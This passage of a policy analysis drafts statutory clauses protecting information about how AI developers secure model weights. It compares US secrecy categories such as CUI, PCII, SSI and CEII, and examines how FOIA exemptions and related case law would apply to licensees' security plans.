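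> Clause 1. Model Security Information is unclassified information that reveals a licensee's detailed measures for protecting model weights. It includes the security plan, network design, access lists, response procedures and unfixed weaknesses. It also includes the regulator's description of the attacker that a plan must defeat.

This follows the nuclear definition closely, and it would protect both the plan and the threat description. But it would be hard to apply to a developer's network design. Unlike a nuclear plant's alarm layout, which is a drawing, the design is spread over thousands of configuration files, work tickets and lines of code that engineers edit all day. If every one of them counted, engineers would break the law in the course of ordinary work. The nuclear rules protect the "composite" security plan, and an AI law could likewise focus on documents that put the pieces together.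 A spy inside the company could still assemble the plan from the pieces over time, so the licence would need separate rules for those.

> Clause 2. The regulator may restrict information only if it finds that disclosure would make theft of model weights, or tampering with them, significantly more likely. It must use the lightest restriction that will work. It may not restrict the results of safety tests, reports of harm caused by a model, or the fact that weights have been stolen.

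The last sentence serves the same purpose as Congress's exception for shipment routes. Developers will be tempted to stretch any secrecy category to cover bad news, and the public has a strong interest in knowing that a model can help someone make a weapon. Some cases would be hard. For example, a test report might describe the isolated network used for the test, and the developer would have to remove that page and publish the rest.

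> Clause 3. Everyone who receives Model Security Information under this law must protect it. This duty does not stop anyone from reporting a danger or a violation to the regulator, the police or a committee of Congress.

A developer depends on cloud companies, hardware makers and cooling contractors, so a law that bound only licensees would miss many of the people who know about the management cards. The nuclear rules are broader than this clause and cover anyone who acquires SGI by any means. Read literally, they would apply to a journalist who received a leaked plan, and punishing her would raise serious free-speech questions. Limiting the duty to people who received the information under the law avoids most of these questions, but it means the law could not stop publication after a leak. A contractor in another country might ignore the law altogether, so the licensee should be held responsible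 for anyone it chooses to tell.

> Clause 4. A trained employee of the licensee marks each document and records the reason. The marking lapses after twelve months unless the licensee renews it. The regulator may remove it sooner.

SGI markings have no general expiry date. That probably matters less at a power station, where a wall stays in the same place for decades, than at an AI licensee. Once the AI licensee has replaced its cards in April, the paragraph about the old ones is nearly worthless, and staff who have to lock up thousands of outdated pages will get careless with the current ones. Some old material, such as floor plans, keeps its value, and the licensee could renew the markings on it.

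> Clause 5. A person may read Model Security Information only if their work requires it and they have passed a criminal-records check and a background review. The licensee may not refuse access because of citizenship alone.

The nuclear model suits AI better than the clearance system does here. Under it, the Canadian engineer who looks after the cards could read the plan for his own site, although he could not read a classified report about the people attacking it. But an FBI records check reveals little about someone who moved to the United States two years ago. Asking his home government for its records may help if he comes from Canada, but if he comes from the country that runs the hostile service, the request would reveal his whereabouts to that service. An intelligence agency could instead check names against its own files, possibly through the vetting help mentioned in NSPM-11.

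> Clause 6. The licensee keeps its plan on a restricted system that records who reads each page. Authorised staff may view the plan over an encrypted connection but may not download it. No search engine, meeting recorder or AI assistant may process the plan without the regulator's approval. Descriptions of unfixed weaknesses stay on computers with no network connection.

This is a compromise between the current nuclear rule and the proposed one. A security team spread over three data centres could not keep a plan up to date on one machine in a safe. But the NRC's argument that its attackers are not states does not apply to a regulator that faces state attackers. Keeping descriptions of unfixed weaknesses offline protects the few pages that would help a thief most, while the rest gets something closer to modified handling. The restriction on AI tools responds to the allegation that Alfozan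 used Codex to ask about OpenAI's meetings. Companies would find this restriction irritating, since their engineers now do much of their work through such tools.

> Clause 7. The plan sets out commitments that the licensee must keep at all times, and an annex lists the current settings. The licensee may change the annex without permission but must tell the regulator within three days if a change weakens a commitment.

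A nuclear regulator can approve a security plan and expect the plant to look much the same a year later. An AI licensee's network might be replaced within two months of approval, and requiring approval for each change would leave known vulnerabilities open while officials reviewed the fixes. The plan would therefore contain commitments that can survive a change of firewall, such as "no one person can copy a complete set of weights", and the annex would describe the firewall itself. The regulator would have to check often that the settings still met the plan's commitments, so it would need more technical staff than it would under yearly approvals.

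> Clause 8. The regulator reviews its description of the attacker every six months. It puts details in a classified annex only when it cannot safely include them in the main text. It may not penalise a licensee for failing to stop an attack method described only in an annex the licensee was not allowed to read.

The last sentence would give officials a reason to write usable tearlines. Without it, they could hide the hard parts of the threat in the annex and fine the licensee for missing them. But a developer might put off getting clearances so that it never had to answer for what the annex contained. The regulator could deal with that by requiring every licensee to get at least one person cleared.

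> Clause 9. The regulator may not withhold Model Security Information from the responsible committees of Congress. Each year the regulator publishes how many documents carry the marking, how many requests for access it refused and how many leaks it found. Parties to a licensing hearing may read what they need under the same duties as everyone else, but a competitor must appoint an independent expert to read the material instead.

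Congress let the NRC's quarterly reports lapse, and a yearly count would restore some of the information they provided without helping spies. The rule on competitors has no close nuclear equivalent. Opponents in a reactor case are often neighbours and campaigners, but the party most eager to read one AI developer's security plan might be another developer, which could use it to copy the defences or recruit the sixty people who can read the weights.

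> Clause 10. A person who breaks these rules carelessly pays a fine. A person who breaks them on purpose commits a crime, with a heavier sentence if they meant to help a foreign government.

Ding's case suggests that the heavier sentence would be hard to obtain, since his theft convictions stood but his espionage convictions did not. Under clause 10, prosecutors could at least charge a similar employee with deliberately disclosing a security plan, without having to show who it was meant for.

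## Controlled unclassified information and other protective categories

Congress would have to pass the ten clauses above. If Congress created a licence without secrecy rules, the regulator would have to use existing labels. The regulator could probably mark most of a security plan as controlled unclassified information (CUI), and its officials would then have to protect their copy. But the label would not bind the licensee or determine whether a journalist could obtain the plan. Congress has written stronger rules for chemical plants, transport and the electricity grid, but they cover very little of what an AI developer does.

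### How the CUI programme works

Federal agencies used to mark sensitive unclassified documents with their own labels, such as "for official use only". In November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which replaced these labels with a single system. The National Archives runs the system through its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), and the detailed rules are in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016).

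An official can mark a document as CUI only if the information fits a category in a public online registry, and each category cites the law, regulation or policy that authorizes it. The registry has more than 100 categories, according to Mondaq's *Last Call* (2026). An AI regulator could ask ISOO to add one for model security, but it would have to name the authority for it. The regulator could cite its own regulation if the licensing law gave it the power to make one.

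Some of these authorities require or permit agencies to protect information without specifying how. That information is CUI Basic, and a standard set of controls applies. If the authority sets its own controls, the information is CUI Specified. Agencies then follow those controls and use the Basic ones for anything the authority doesn't cover. Specified controls are often stricter than Basic ones, but they may just be different.

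The access test for CUI Basic is looser than need to know. Under the rules, an official may share the information with anyone whose access serves a "lawful Government purpose", and agencies are to encourage such sharing. A regulator that wanted to keep an inspector from seeing other developers' plans would have to apply one of the CUI registry's approved limits on distribution.

Suppose the regulator writes to the licensee about the old remote-management cards at Site C. Each page with protected information has a banner reading "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", and the first page shows which agency applied the label. If the information were CUI Specified, the banner would also name the category. The envelope must not show that it contains CUI.

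Where feasible, the letter must also state when protection ends. The regulator might choose 18 April, when the new cards arrive, but the engineers could take another month to install them. A later date would be safer, because readers may treat the letter as uncontrolled from the date it gives.

Officials may not use the controlled unclassified information label to hide negligence or spare anyone embarrassment. An authorised reader who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they prefer, but must keep protecting the document until the agency decides.

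The CUI programme has no general penalty for leaks. An agency can discipline its own staff, and some of the laws behind particular categories carry fines or prison terms. For many CUI Basic categories, the registry lists no sanction.

### Security controls for companies

Special Publication 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard for protecting CUI on a company's computers. It covers areas including who may log in, what the system records, how staff encrypt files and what they do after a breach. Its second revision, which defence contractors still use, has 110 requirements. The third, from May 2024, reorganises them and adds others, such as keeping an inventory of software.

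Under the CUI rules, a licence is one of the agreements that can bind a company, so the regulator could make SP 800-171 a condition of every AI licence. Each licence would also have to state that misuse of CUI can bring any penalties set by other laws, and that the licensee must report any failure to follow the handling rules.

This might not be enough protection for a letter that lists ways into a data centre. The default controls for CUI Basic assume that a leak would do "moderate" harm, although an agreement can set a higher level. NIST publishes enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, for information tied to critical programmes or high-value assets. It finalised a new version on 13 May 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). A regulator worried about foreign intelligence services would probably want to add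 some of the enhanced requirements.

The Pentagon has included SP 800-171 in its contracts since 2017, but many civilian agencies have no equivalent. In January 2025 the government proposed extending SP 800-171 to contractors across all agencies through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchases. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a revised proposal published on 23 June 2026.

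Under both versions, the agency fills in a form listing the CUI the contractor should expect. This should help, because companies complain that agencies often fail to mark CUI clearly. The first version gave contractors eight hours to report an actual or suspected incident. The new version gives them 72 hours from discovery and covers only actual incidents, such as an unauthorised disclosure. It also drops a passage on contractors' liability and requires the third revision of SP 800-171.

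The rule was still pending in early October, when lawyers said it could arrive by the end of the year (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*). No final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final rule would not apply to a licensee that sells nothing to the government. The FAR covers purchases, not licences, so the regulator would still have to write its own terms.

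The regulator would also have to decide who checks that licensees meet the standard. The Pentagon had planned to require outside assessments of many more suppliers from 10 November 2026, but it suspended that plan in July because of the cost and a shortage of assessors. Suppliers must still assess themselves. If they lie about the result, the government can sue them under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive it to get paid. The Justice Department has recovered more than $80 million in cybersecurity settlements under that law since October 2021, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Rule On CUI And CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit would be weaker against a licensee that receives no federal money.

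Since 19 October, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has required vendors under new large language model contracts to protect government data and report security incidents within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The terms cover officials' prompts and the model's responses, but not the vendor's own description of how it protects the model's weights.

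ISOO has also tightened its supervision of agencies. In September, ISOO (2026) restated what every agency's CUI programme must contain, including staff training and yearly self-inspections. Under a second notice (ISOO, 2026), agencies must submit any waiver of the CUI rules for review within 30 days, and ISOO will post waivers on its website. A critical need to share information at once can justify a waiver, so the regulator could warn a licensee about an attack first and mark the message properly later, though it would still have to tell the licensee that the message was CUI.

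### What a CUI marking does not do

If a journalist files a FOIA request for the regulator's letter about Site C, the official handling it must base the decision on what the letter contains and whether a FOIA exemption covers it, not on the CUI banner. An agency also may not cite FOIA as its authority for marking a document as CUI. Otherwise it could restrict a letter because FOIA might exempt it, and then refuse the request because the letter was restricted.

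The marking also does not restrict how the licensee protects its own copy of the plan, because the rules exclude information that a company holds in its own systems if it did not come from the government and the company did not create it for the government.

If the licence included CUI terms, the licensee would have to keep the regulator's letter on a system that met SP 800-171. It could still keep its own plan on an ordinary shared drive, even though the letter would mention the nine maintenance ports at Site C because the plan described them.

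The regulator would have a weak argument that a company writes a plan "for" the government when a licence demands it, since companies file many documents because the law requires them, and the licensee would need a security plan anyway. A simpler solution would be a licence condition requiring the licensee to keep its plan on a system that meets SP 800-171, whatever the plan's label. The cooling contractor holds no licence, so the licensee would have to put the same condition in the contractor's contract.

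### Why the voluntary category does not suit a licence

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) looks like a better label for a plan. Congress created it in 2002 because companies that ran power grids and telephone networks were reluctant to tell the government about their weaknesses. It covers information about threats, vulnerabilities and operational experience that companies share voluntarily, according to the National Archives' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*. The company must ask for protection when it submits the information, and CISA, which runs the programme, must confirm that the information qualifies.

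Agencies can't release Protected Critical Infrastructure Information under the Freedom of Information Act, and states can't release it under their own records laws. Only people with training and a need to know may read it. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed.

But the statute does not treat a submission as voluntary if a company provides the information as the basis for a licensing or permitting decision, or during regulatory proceedings. A security plan that a company files to get its licence is therefore outside the category. CISA could not include such plans by interpreting its own rules generously, because the exclusion is in the statute.

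The limits on use would be just as awkward. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024) exempts this information from FOIA and restricts how agencies may use it. They may use it to protect infrastructure, but they need the company's written consent to use it for other regulatory purposes. If the company submitted the information in good faith, no one may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without that consent.

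Suppose the licensee tells CISA about its old cards in January and asks for PCII protection. In March, the security regulator wants to fine the licensee for leaving them in place. The regulator can't rely on CISA's copy of the disclosure, but it can inspect the cards or use its own powers to demand the facts, and then act on what it learns. The law preserves these options so that a company can't put evidence out of reach by volunteering it first. However, information the regulator obtains by demand is not PCII, so it would need another form of protection.

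These limits make sense for CISA, which depends on companies to volunteer information. They would defeat the purpose of a licence, because the regulator has to be able to refuse one when a plan is inadequate. PCII could still be useful for reports that the licence does not require, such as a new flaw in a card that hospitals and banks also use. AI is not officially a critical infrastructure sector, which might cause difficulty, although a large data centre may qualify under an existing sector such as information technology.

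### Chemicals, transport and energy

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk chemical plants to send the government a vulnerability assessment and a security plan. Congress created a category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), to protect both documents and related inspection records. Only people with training and a need to know could read it. The rules bound companies as well as officials, and a leak could lead to civil penalties. The statute shielded CVI from public disclosure and required officials to treat it like classified information in enforcement proceedings. Of the four sector categories, CVI was the closest to what an AI regulator would need.

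Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023. CISA could no longer inspect sites, require them to follow their plans or demand new filings, but it still held thousands of plans. In January 2024, intruders broke into the online system that contained them.

The lapse also left doubt about whether the plans are still legally protected. The bar on disclosure is in the same part of the law as the authority that expired, so someone requesting a plan could argue that the bar had expired too. CISA could reply that the bar still covers plans written while the law was in force, and it could also rely on other FOIA exemptions. It is also unclear whether a company could still be fined for leaking its own plan. An AI licensing law with an expiry date should therefore specify that the secrecy rules outlast the licences, because a stolen floor plan would be just as useful after the law expired.

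Airlines, airports and other transport operators handle Sensitive Security Information (SSI) under rules from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The statute, section 114(r) of title 49 of the US Code, lets the TSA restrict information if disclosure would harm transport security, invade someone's privacy or reveal trade secrets. Like Safeguards Information, SSI covers information going both ways, including operators' security programmes and threat information that the government sends them. Readers must have a need to know, and the TSA can require background checks. Operators must protect their own copies, and anyone covered by the rules who leaks SSI can face a civil penalty. The statute overrides FOIA, but it forbids the TSA from using the label to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

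In 2003 an air marshal, Robert MacLean, told a reporter that the TSA planned to cut marshals from overnight flights to save money. The TSA fired him for disclosing sensitive security information (SSI). In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him, because federal law protects whistleblowers unless a law specifically prohibits what they disclosed. The Court held that the TSA's regulations against disclosing SSI did not count as a law for this purpose. If Congress left an AI regulator to write its own secrecy rules, the regulator's staff could have the same defence. CUI markings do not remove whistleblower protection either.

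The energy category has two names, both abbreviated CEII. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) created Critical Energy Infrastructure Information after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress added Critical Electric Infrastructure Information in 2015 through section 215A of the Federal Power Act. According to the National Archives' *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information*, the information must be useful to someone planning an attack and do more than give a general location. A company that files a document requests the label, and FERC decides whether to grant it. The label lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it.

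CEII is easier for outsiders to obtain than the other categories. A researcher, or a lawyer for a town near a proposed power line, can request it by explaining why they need it and signing a nondisclosure agreement. Federal and state agencies may not release it under public records laws. Officials who leak it face discipline, and a recipient who breaks the agreement can lose access and face legal action. Separate cybersecurity standards for the grid, rather than FERC's CEII rules, govern how a utility keeps its own copy.

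### The categories compared

Here "barred" means that a statute forbids release to the public, not that nobody outside the government can ever see the information.

| Category | Statute | Trigger | Access test | Penalty for a leak | Public disclosure | Binds the company's own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 | Details of how a nuclear licensee protects its site or materials | Need to know, criminal-records check and background check | Civil fines, and criminal charges if wilful | Barred | Yes |
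| PCII | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Voluntary submission with a request for protection | Need to know and training | Up to a year in prison and dismissal, for federal employees | Barred | No |
| CVI | Homeland Security Act, title XXI (authority lapsed in July 2023) | Assessments, plans and inspections under the chemical programme | Need to know and training | Civil penalties | Barred while the programme ran, now open to argument | Yes while the programme ran, now unclear |
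| SSI | 49 U.S.C. 114(r) | TSA finding that disclosure would harm transport security, privacy or trade secrets | Need to know, with background checks if the TSA requires them | Civil penalties | Barred | Yes |
| CEII | Federal Power Act, section 215A | FERC decision, usually at the filer's request | A stated need and a nondisclosure agreement, for outsiders | Discipline for officials, legal action against recipients | Barred | No, though grid standards cover some of it |
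| CUI Basic | Varies by category | A match with a registry category | Lawful government purpose | None of its own | The marking has no effect | No |

An AI regulator could not simply adopt the transport or nuclear label, even though both would protect its files well. Each depends on a statute about a particular industry, and neither industry includes data centres.

### Three documents from the licensee

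The licensee sends the regulator a floor plan of Site C, its insider-threat procedure and a report by outside testers who tried to break into its network. The regulator would have to choose a label for each copy it received.

The floor plan could probably go in the registry's category for proprietary business information, because the layout of a server hall has commercial value and the company keeps it secret. The regulator might also use the National Archives' *General Critical Infrastructure Information* category, which covers assets so vital that their loss would weaken national security, the economy or public safety. That category is CUI Basic and rests on a presidential memorandum, which a later president could withdraw. FOIA's Exemption 3 requires a withholding statute, so a label based on a memorandum would not bring the floor plan under it. If the drawing showed the site's electrical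 substation and the company filed it with FERC, that part might qualify as CEII. The city's building department may already hold a similar drawing, and a federal label would not make that drawing secret.

The insider-threat procedure is harder to categorize because the registry's infrastructure categories cover buildings and systems more than staff. The procedure describes how the licensee screens the sixty people who can read the weights, which downloads trigger an alert and who investigates. A spy among the sixty would find it more useful than the floor plan. National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* lists "Personnel Security Information", but only as a provisional category for homeland security. The regulator would probably also categorize the procedure as proprietary business information, and use a privacy category for any page that named employees. If the company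 had included a warning sign it learned about in a classified briefing, the sentence describing that sign would be classified and should not be in the document.

The testers' report seems to belong in the category described in the National Archives' *Information Systems Vulnerability Information*, since it lists which attacks succeeded and how. But the two laws that category is based on are part of the statute on federal agencies' own information security. They would clearly cover a test of the regulator's servers, but much less clearly a test of the licensee's. A cautious official would treat the report as proprietary business information, even though the commercial value of a list of vulnerabilities is debatable. If the regulator sent back comments on the report, the licensee would have to protect those comments under any CUI terms in its licence, but it could still email the original report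 to the cooling contractor.

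## Whether the public can obtain a security plan from a federal agency

FOIA determines whether the public can read a security plan, even if the plan is marked CUI. A journalist who asks the regulator for "all security plans submitted by frontier AI licensees" does not have to explain why she wants them, and the regulator cannot control what she does with them. It has to assume that anything it gives her will also reach foreign intelligence services.

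The regulator must release the plans unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. If the journalist sues, the regulator has to justify each refusal to a judge, who can read the plans in private. Under current law, Exemption 4, for confidential business information, would probably protect most of a plan. Exemptions 1 and 7(F) might cover a few pages, and Exemption 3 would cover nothing unless Congress passed a new statute.

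### Exemption 1 and a company's own document

Exemption 1 covers records that are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order, according to the *Overview of Exemptions* from the Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB). The current order, Executive Order 13526, lets officials classify information about weaknesses in infrastructure that matters to national security. A security plan could fit that description.

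The plan is hard to classify because it belongs to the licensee, not the government. The regulator controls its own copy but not the information in it, since the licensee can still share the original. A court would probably reject the claim that a company's floor plan became classified when a copy was filed with the regulator.

Exemption 1 would protect an analyst's memo comparing the plan with the intercepted message, and any sentence in the plan that came from a classified briefing. Officials can also classify a record after someone has requested it, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes. But the journalist asked for the plans, and Exemption 1 would protect very little of each one.

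### Exemption 3 and the missing statute

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. According to the text published by the Department of Justice, that statute must either give officials no discretion to release the information or specify what they may withhold. If Congress passed the statute after the OPEN FOIA Act of October 2009, it must also cite section 552(b)(3), which is Exemption 3.

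Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act qualifies under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act without citing it, because the section dates from 1980 and the citation requirement applies only to laws enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009. A new AI law would have to cite 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3). Without that citation, a clause ordering the regulator to keep plans "strictly confidential" would not bring them under the exemption. The ten clauses on Model Security Information also lack the citation, so they would bind everyone who receives a plan but would not bring the plan under Exemption 3.

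No current federal statute seems to exempt AI developers' security plans from disclosure in the way Exemption 3 requires, so the exemption would not cover them today. Congress has considered language that might change that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, cites the required paragraph. It would protect information that companies share with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and forbid publishing it without the company's consent.

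The draft would also stop any government in the United States from using that information to regulate the activity it describes. A security regulator bound by this clause could read that a licensee's cards were out of date but be unable to act. The clause might undermine the draft's own audit scheme, under which CAISI reads audit reports and refers problems to the Attorney General. The clause would expire after three years with the rest of its section, which could leave the same doubt about old files that the lapse of the chemical programme left.

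In a separate passage on incident reports, the draft would give a developer 15 days to report a theft of weights and would let only staff with a specific need to know read the report. That passage does not cite section 552(b)(3), so a journalist could argue that Exemption 3 does not apply to the report.

Representative Bob Latta proposed a better clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies that agree to delay a dangerous model and want protection from antitrust law would first have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Both would withhold the notices "without discretion" under section 552(b)(3), but officials could still use a notice to decide whether to ask a court to stop the companies. The amendment shows that a clause can keep information from the public without preventing the government from acting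 on it, although it does not cover security plans.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The section that requires this has no withholding clause. It would let an advisory board close its meetings to discuss matters that FOIA already exempts, but that doesn't create a new exemption. If someone requested the weights, the NSA would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold them.

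### Exemption 4, from nuclear safety reports to food stamps

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, limits "trade secret" to things used in making a product. A guard roster doesn't fit that definition, so most of a security plan would have to qualify as confidential commercial information to be withheld under Exemption 4.

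In 1974 the D.C. Circuit ruled that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the court limited that test to information that a company had to provide, and protected any commercial information that a company provided voluntarily and would not customarily release. The case concerned safety reports that a nonprofit consortium of nuclear utilities had compiled from plant employees' candid comments and given to the NRC, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

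An AI licensee would have to submit its plan, so under *Critical Mass* the regulator would have needed to meet the harder test to withhold it. The regulator could have argued that a thief might pass the weights to a competitor, but a judge might have answered that the test concerned competition, not espionage. Although a volunteered plan would be just as useful to an attacker, it would have been protected from disclosure without this argument.

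The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for figures on food-stamp spending at individual stores. The Court held that "confidential" means "private" or "secret", as it ordinarily did when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. At least one federal judge in Washington has since applied the easier *Critical Mass* test to compelled information as well.

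The Court did not decide whether the government's assurance of confidentiality is essential. An AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty by promising confidentiality in its rules, but it would have to word its forms carefully. In a 2021 case about farm loans, the application form mentioned FOIA and the Privacy Act. The judge took this as a warning that officials might disclose the information, and found that the government had given no assurance.

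The licensee would also have to show that it keeps its plan private. Courts look for restricted access, markings and nondisclosure agreements, and they expect the details in a sworn statement. A licensee that left its plan on an ordinary shared drive, or emailed it to a cooling contractor without a nondisclosure agreement, would weaken the regulator's case for withholding it.

The journalist's best argument might be that parts of the plan are not commercial. In 2021 a New York judge found that the Justice Department had not shown that Volkswagen's compliance programme was commercial information. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. On that reasoning, a guard's response time would not become commercial just because a thief could use it. The regulator could reply that protecting data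 centres is part of running an AI business, and that the judges in *Critical Mass* treated nuclear safety reports as commercial. The regulator would probably win on network design, but it is less likely to win on guard rosters.

The regulator's letter about weaknesses at Site C would be harder to protect. Exemption 4 covers information obtained from a person, which includes a company but not the federal government. Company information keeps its protection when an agency summarises it in an audit or inspection report, according to training slides from the Department of Justice. The regulator could therefore withhold drill times it copied from the plan, but it might have to release its own conclusion that Site C could not stop a bribed technician.

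Exemption 5 protects agencies' internal advice, but this letter went to a company. Bank regulators rarely face this problem because Exemption 8 covers their examination reports. Exemption 8 applies only to financial institutions, so Congress would have to write a similar exemption for AI.

### What *Milner* took away

Before 2011 the regulator might have used Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Courts had read those words broadly to cover internal documents that could help people evade the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2", and agencies used it to withhold sensitive security material.

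Glen Milner, an activist in the Puget Sound area, asked the Navy for maps and data showing the minimum distances for safely storing explosives at a base on Indian Island. The Navy refused, arguing that disclosure would threaten the base and its neighbours, according to the Department of Justice.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act covers only personnel matters, so the Navy could not use it to withhold blast maps. The Court pointed the Navy to Exemptions 1, 3 and 7, and said that the government could ask Congress for help if those were not enough. An AI regulator therefore could not use "High 2", the broader reading of Exemption 2 that the Court rejected, to withhold its inspection manual or its description of the attacker.

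The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider Exemption 7(F), which covers records compiled for law enforcement if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the Navy had a fair argument under this exemption. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that Milner spent more than eight years on the case and that the Navy never released everything he wanted.

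Courts have since accepted 7(F) for some security records. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit allowed a federal agency to withhold maps showing which areas would flood if dams on the Rio Grande failed. In 2015 it accepted the exemption for a government procedure for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, such as to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. The court did not require the government to identify who would be in danger, but it sent the case back to determine whether officials could release part of the document.

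An AI regulator would first have to show that it had compiled the plans for law enforcement. Law enforcement can include civil enforcement, but reviewing a licence application may look more like routine administration. The regulator would have a stronger argument once it had opened a case against the licensee.

To use Exemption 7(F), the agency would then have to show a danger to someone's life. Stolen weights might lead to deaths, but only if the thief or a buyer used the model to do something like build a weapon, and a judge might find this too speculative. Pages about guards and entrances pose a more direct danger because an armed intruder could use them. Exemption 7(F) might therefore apply to guard rosters, where Exemption 4 is weakest.

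### What the journalist would receive

Even when an exemption applies, the 2016 amendments to FOIA allow an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The rule does not override other laws that forbid disclosure, and it does not apply to information covered by Exemption 3.

Courts disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, requires harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A federal judge in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough, because requiring more would bring back the competitive-harm test. The licensee's current plan would probably meet either standard, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying for the training. The agency would find it harder to justify withholding the paragraph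 about the old cards a year after the licensee had replaced them.

The regulator must also release any part of a plan that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. It cannot withhold two hundred pages because forty are sensitive. The journalist might receive something like this invented passage:

> 4.2 Network segmentation. The licensee keeps model weights on networks separate from its office systems. At Site [deleted], [three lines deleted under Exemption 4]. New cards arrive on [deleted].

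The first sentence already appears in the licensee's public framework, so releasing it does no harm. The rest shows that officials must redact carefully. A reader could infer from "new cards" that the old ones have a problem, and from the three deleted lines that there is a lot to say about it. A careful official would delete the last sentence too. If the regulator received many such requests, it would need people who understood networks to check the deletions.

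### The licensee's chance to object

Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, an agency normally has to tell a company before releasing information that the company has marked as confidential. The company can object, and the agency must explain its reasons if it decides to release the information anyway. A licensee should mark its plan as confidential when filing it and keep its contact details up to date, because it could lose the chance to object if it misses the agency's email.

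If the regulator rejected its objections, the licensee could file a "reverse FOIA" suit to stop the release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to block the release of reports on its employment practices, which it had filed as a government contractor. The Supreme Court ruled that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. A company therefore cannot sue under FOIA to keep a record secret, but it can ask a court to review the agency's decision under general administrative law. The court can block the release if it would violate another statute.

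That statute is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which covers a company's processes, operations and certain financial information as well as its trade secrets. A federal employee who violates it must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. The Act allows disclosures authorised by law, but in *Chrysler* the Court held that an agency cannot create that authority through a housekeeping rule about its own records. An AI regulator would need authority from Congress to publish parts of plans.

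The D.C. Circuit used to hold that the Trade Secrets Act covered at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4, so an official who could withhold a company's information generally had to do so. *Argus Leader* may have changed this by widening Exemption 4. If the exemption is now broader than the Act, officials could choose to release some parts of a plan without committing a crime. The Ninth Circuit declined to settle the question in 2022. The Act cannot protect information outside Exemption 4, because FOIA itself authorises its disclosure.

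Companies sometimes win these suits. The aircraft manufacturers Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney challenged a Pentagon agency's decision to release records about quality control at their plants. The D.C. Circuit (2010) agreed that the agency had not properly applied Exemption 4 and sent the matter back. A letter about weaknesses at Site C is more like those records than like food-stamp figures, so the licensee's lawyers would probably cite the case.

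### Routes that FOIA does not govern

**Congress.** Agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress. A committee investigating a theft of model weights could ask for the security plans and issue a subpoena if the regulator refused. The regulator might negotiate to have committee staff read them in its offices, but it could not prevent a leak afterwards. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, even if they read a plan aloud.

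The regulator's inspector general could read the security plans it holds during an audit. Inspectors general usually publish their reports, so the public might learn that the regulator had approved plans without checking them. But the law bars inspectors general from publishing information that another statute protects, and they can put sensitive findings in a separate annex.

FOIA doesn't cover the licensee's own copy of the plan, but investors who sued the licensee after a theft could demand it in discovery. The judge would probably limit access to lawyers and experts, though the plan might have to be made public at trial if the case depended on whether the licensee had ignored its own warnings. The licensee could ask the judge to close part of the trial, but judges are reluctant to do that.

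An official who thought the regulator was ignoring the nine maintenance ports could tell Congress or an inspector general, but telling a reporter would be riskier. The air marshal Robert MacLean kept his whistleblower protection because no statute specifically prohibited what he disclosed. A law ordering the regulator to withhold security plans might be such a statute, so its drafters would have to decide whether they wanted to remove that protection from officials who disclose the plans to reporters.

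### A withholding provision for AI

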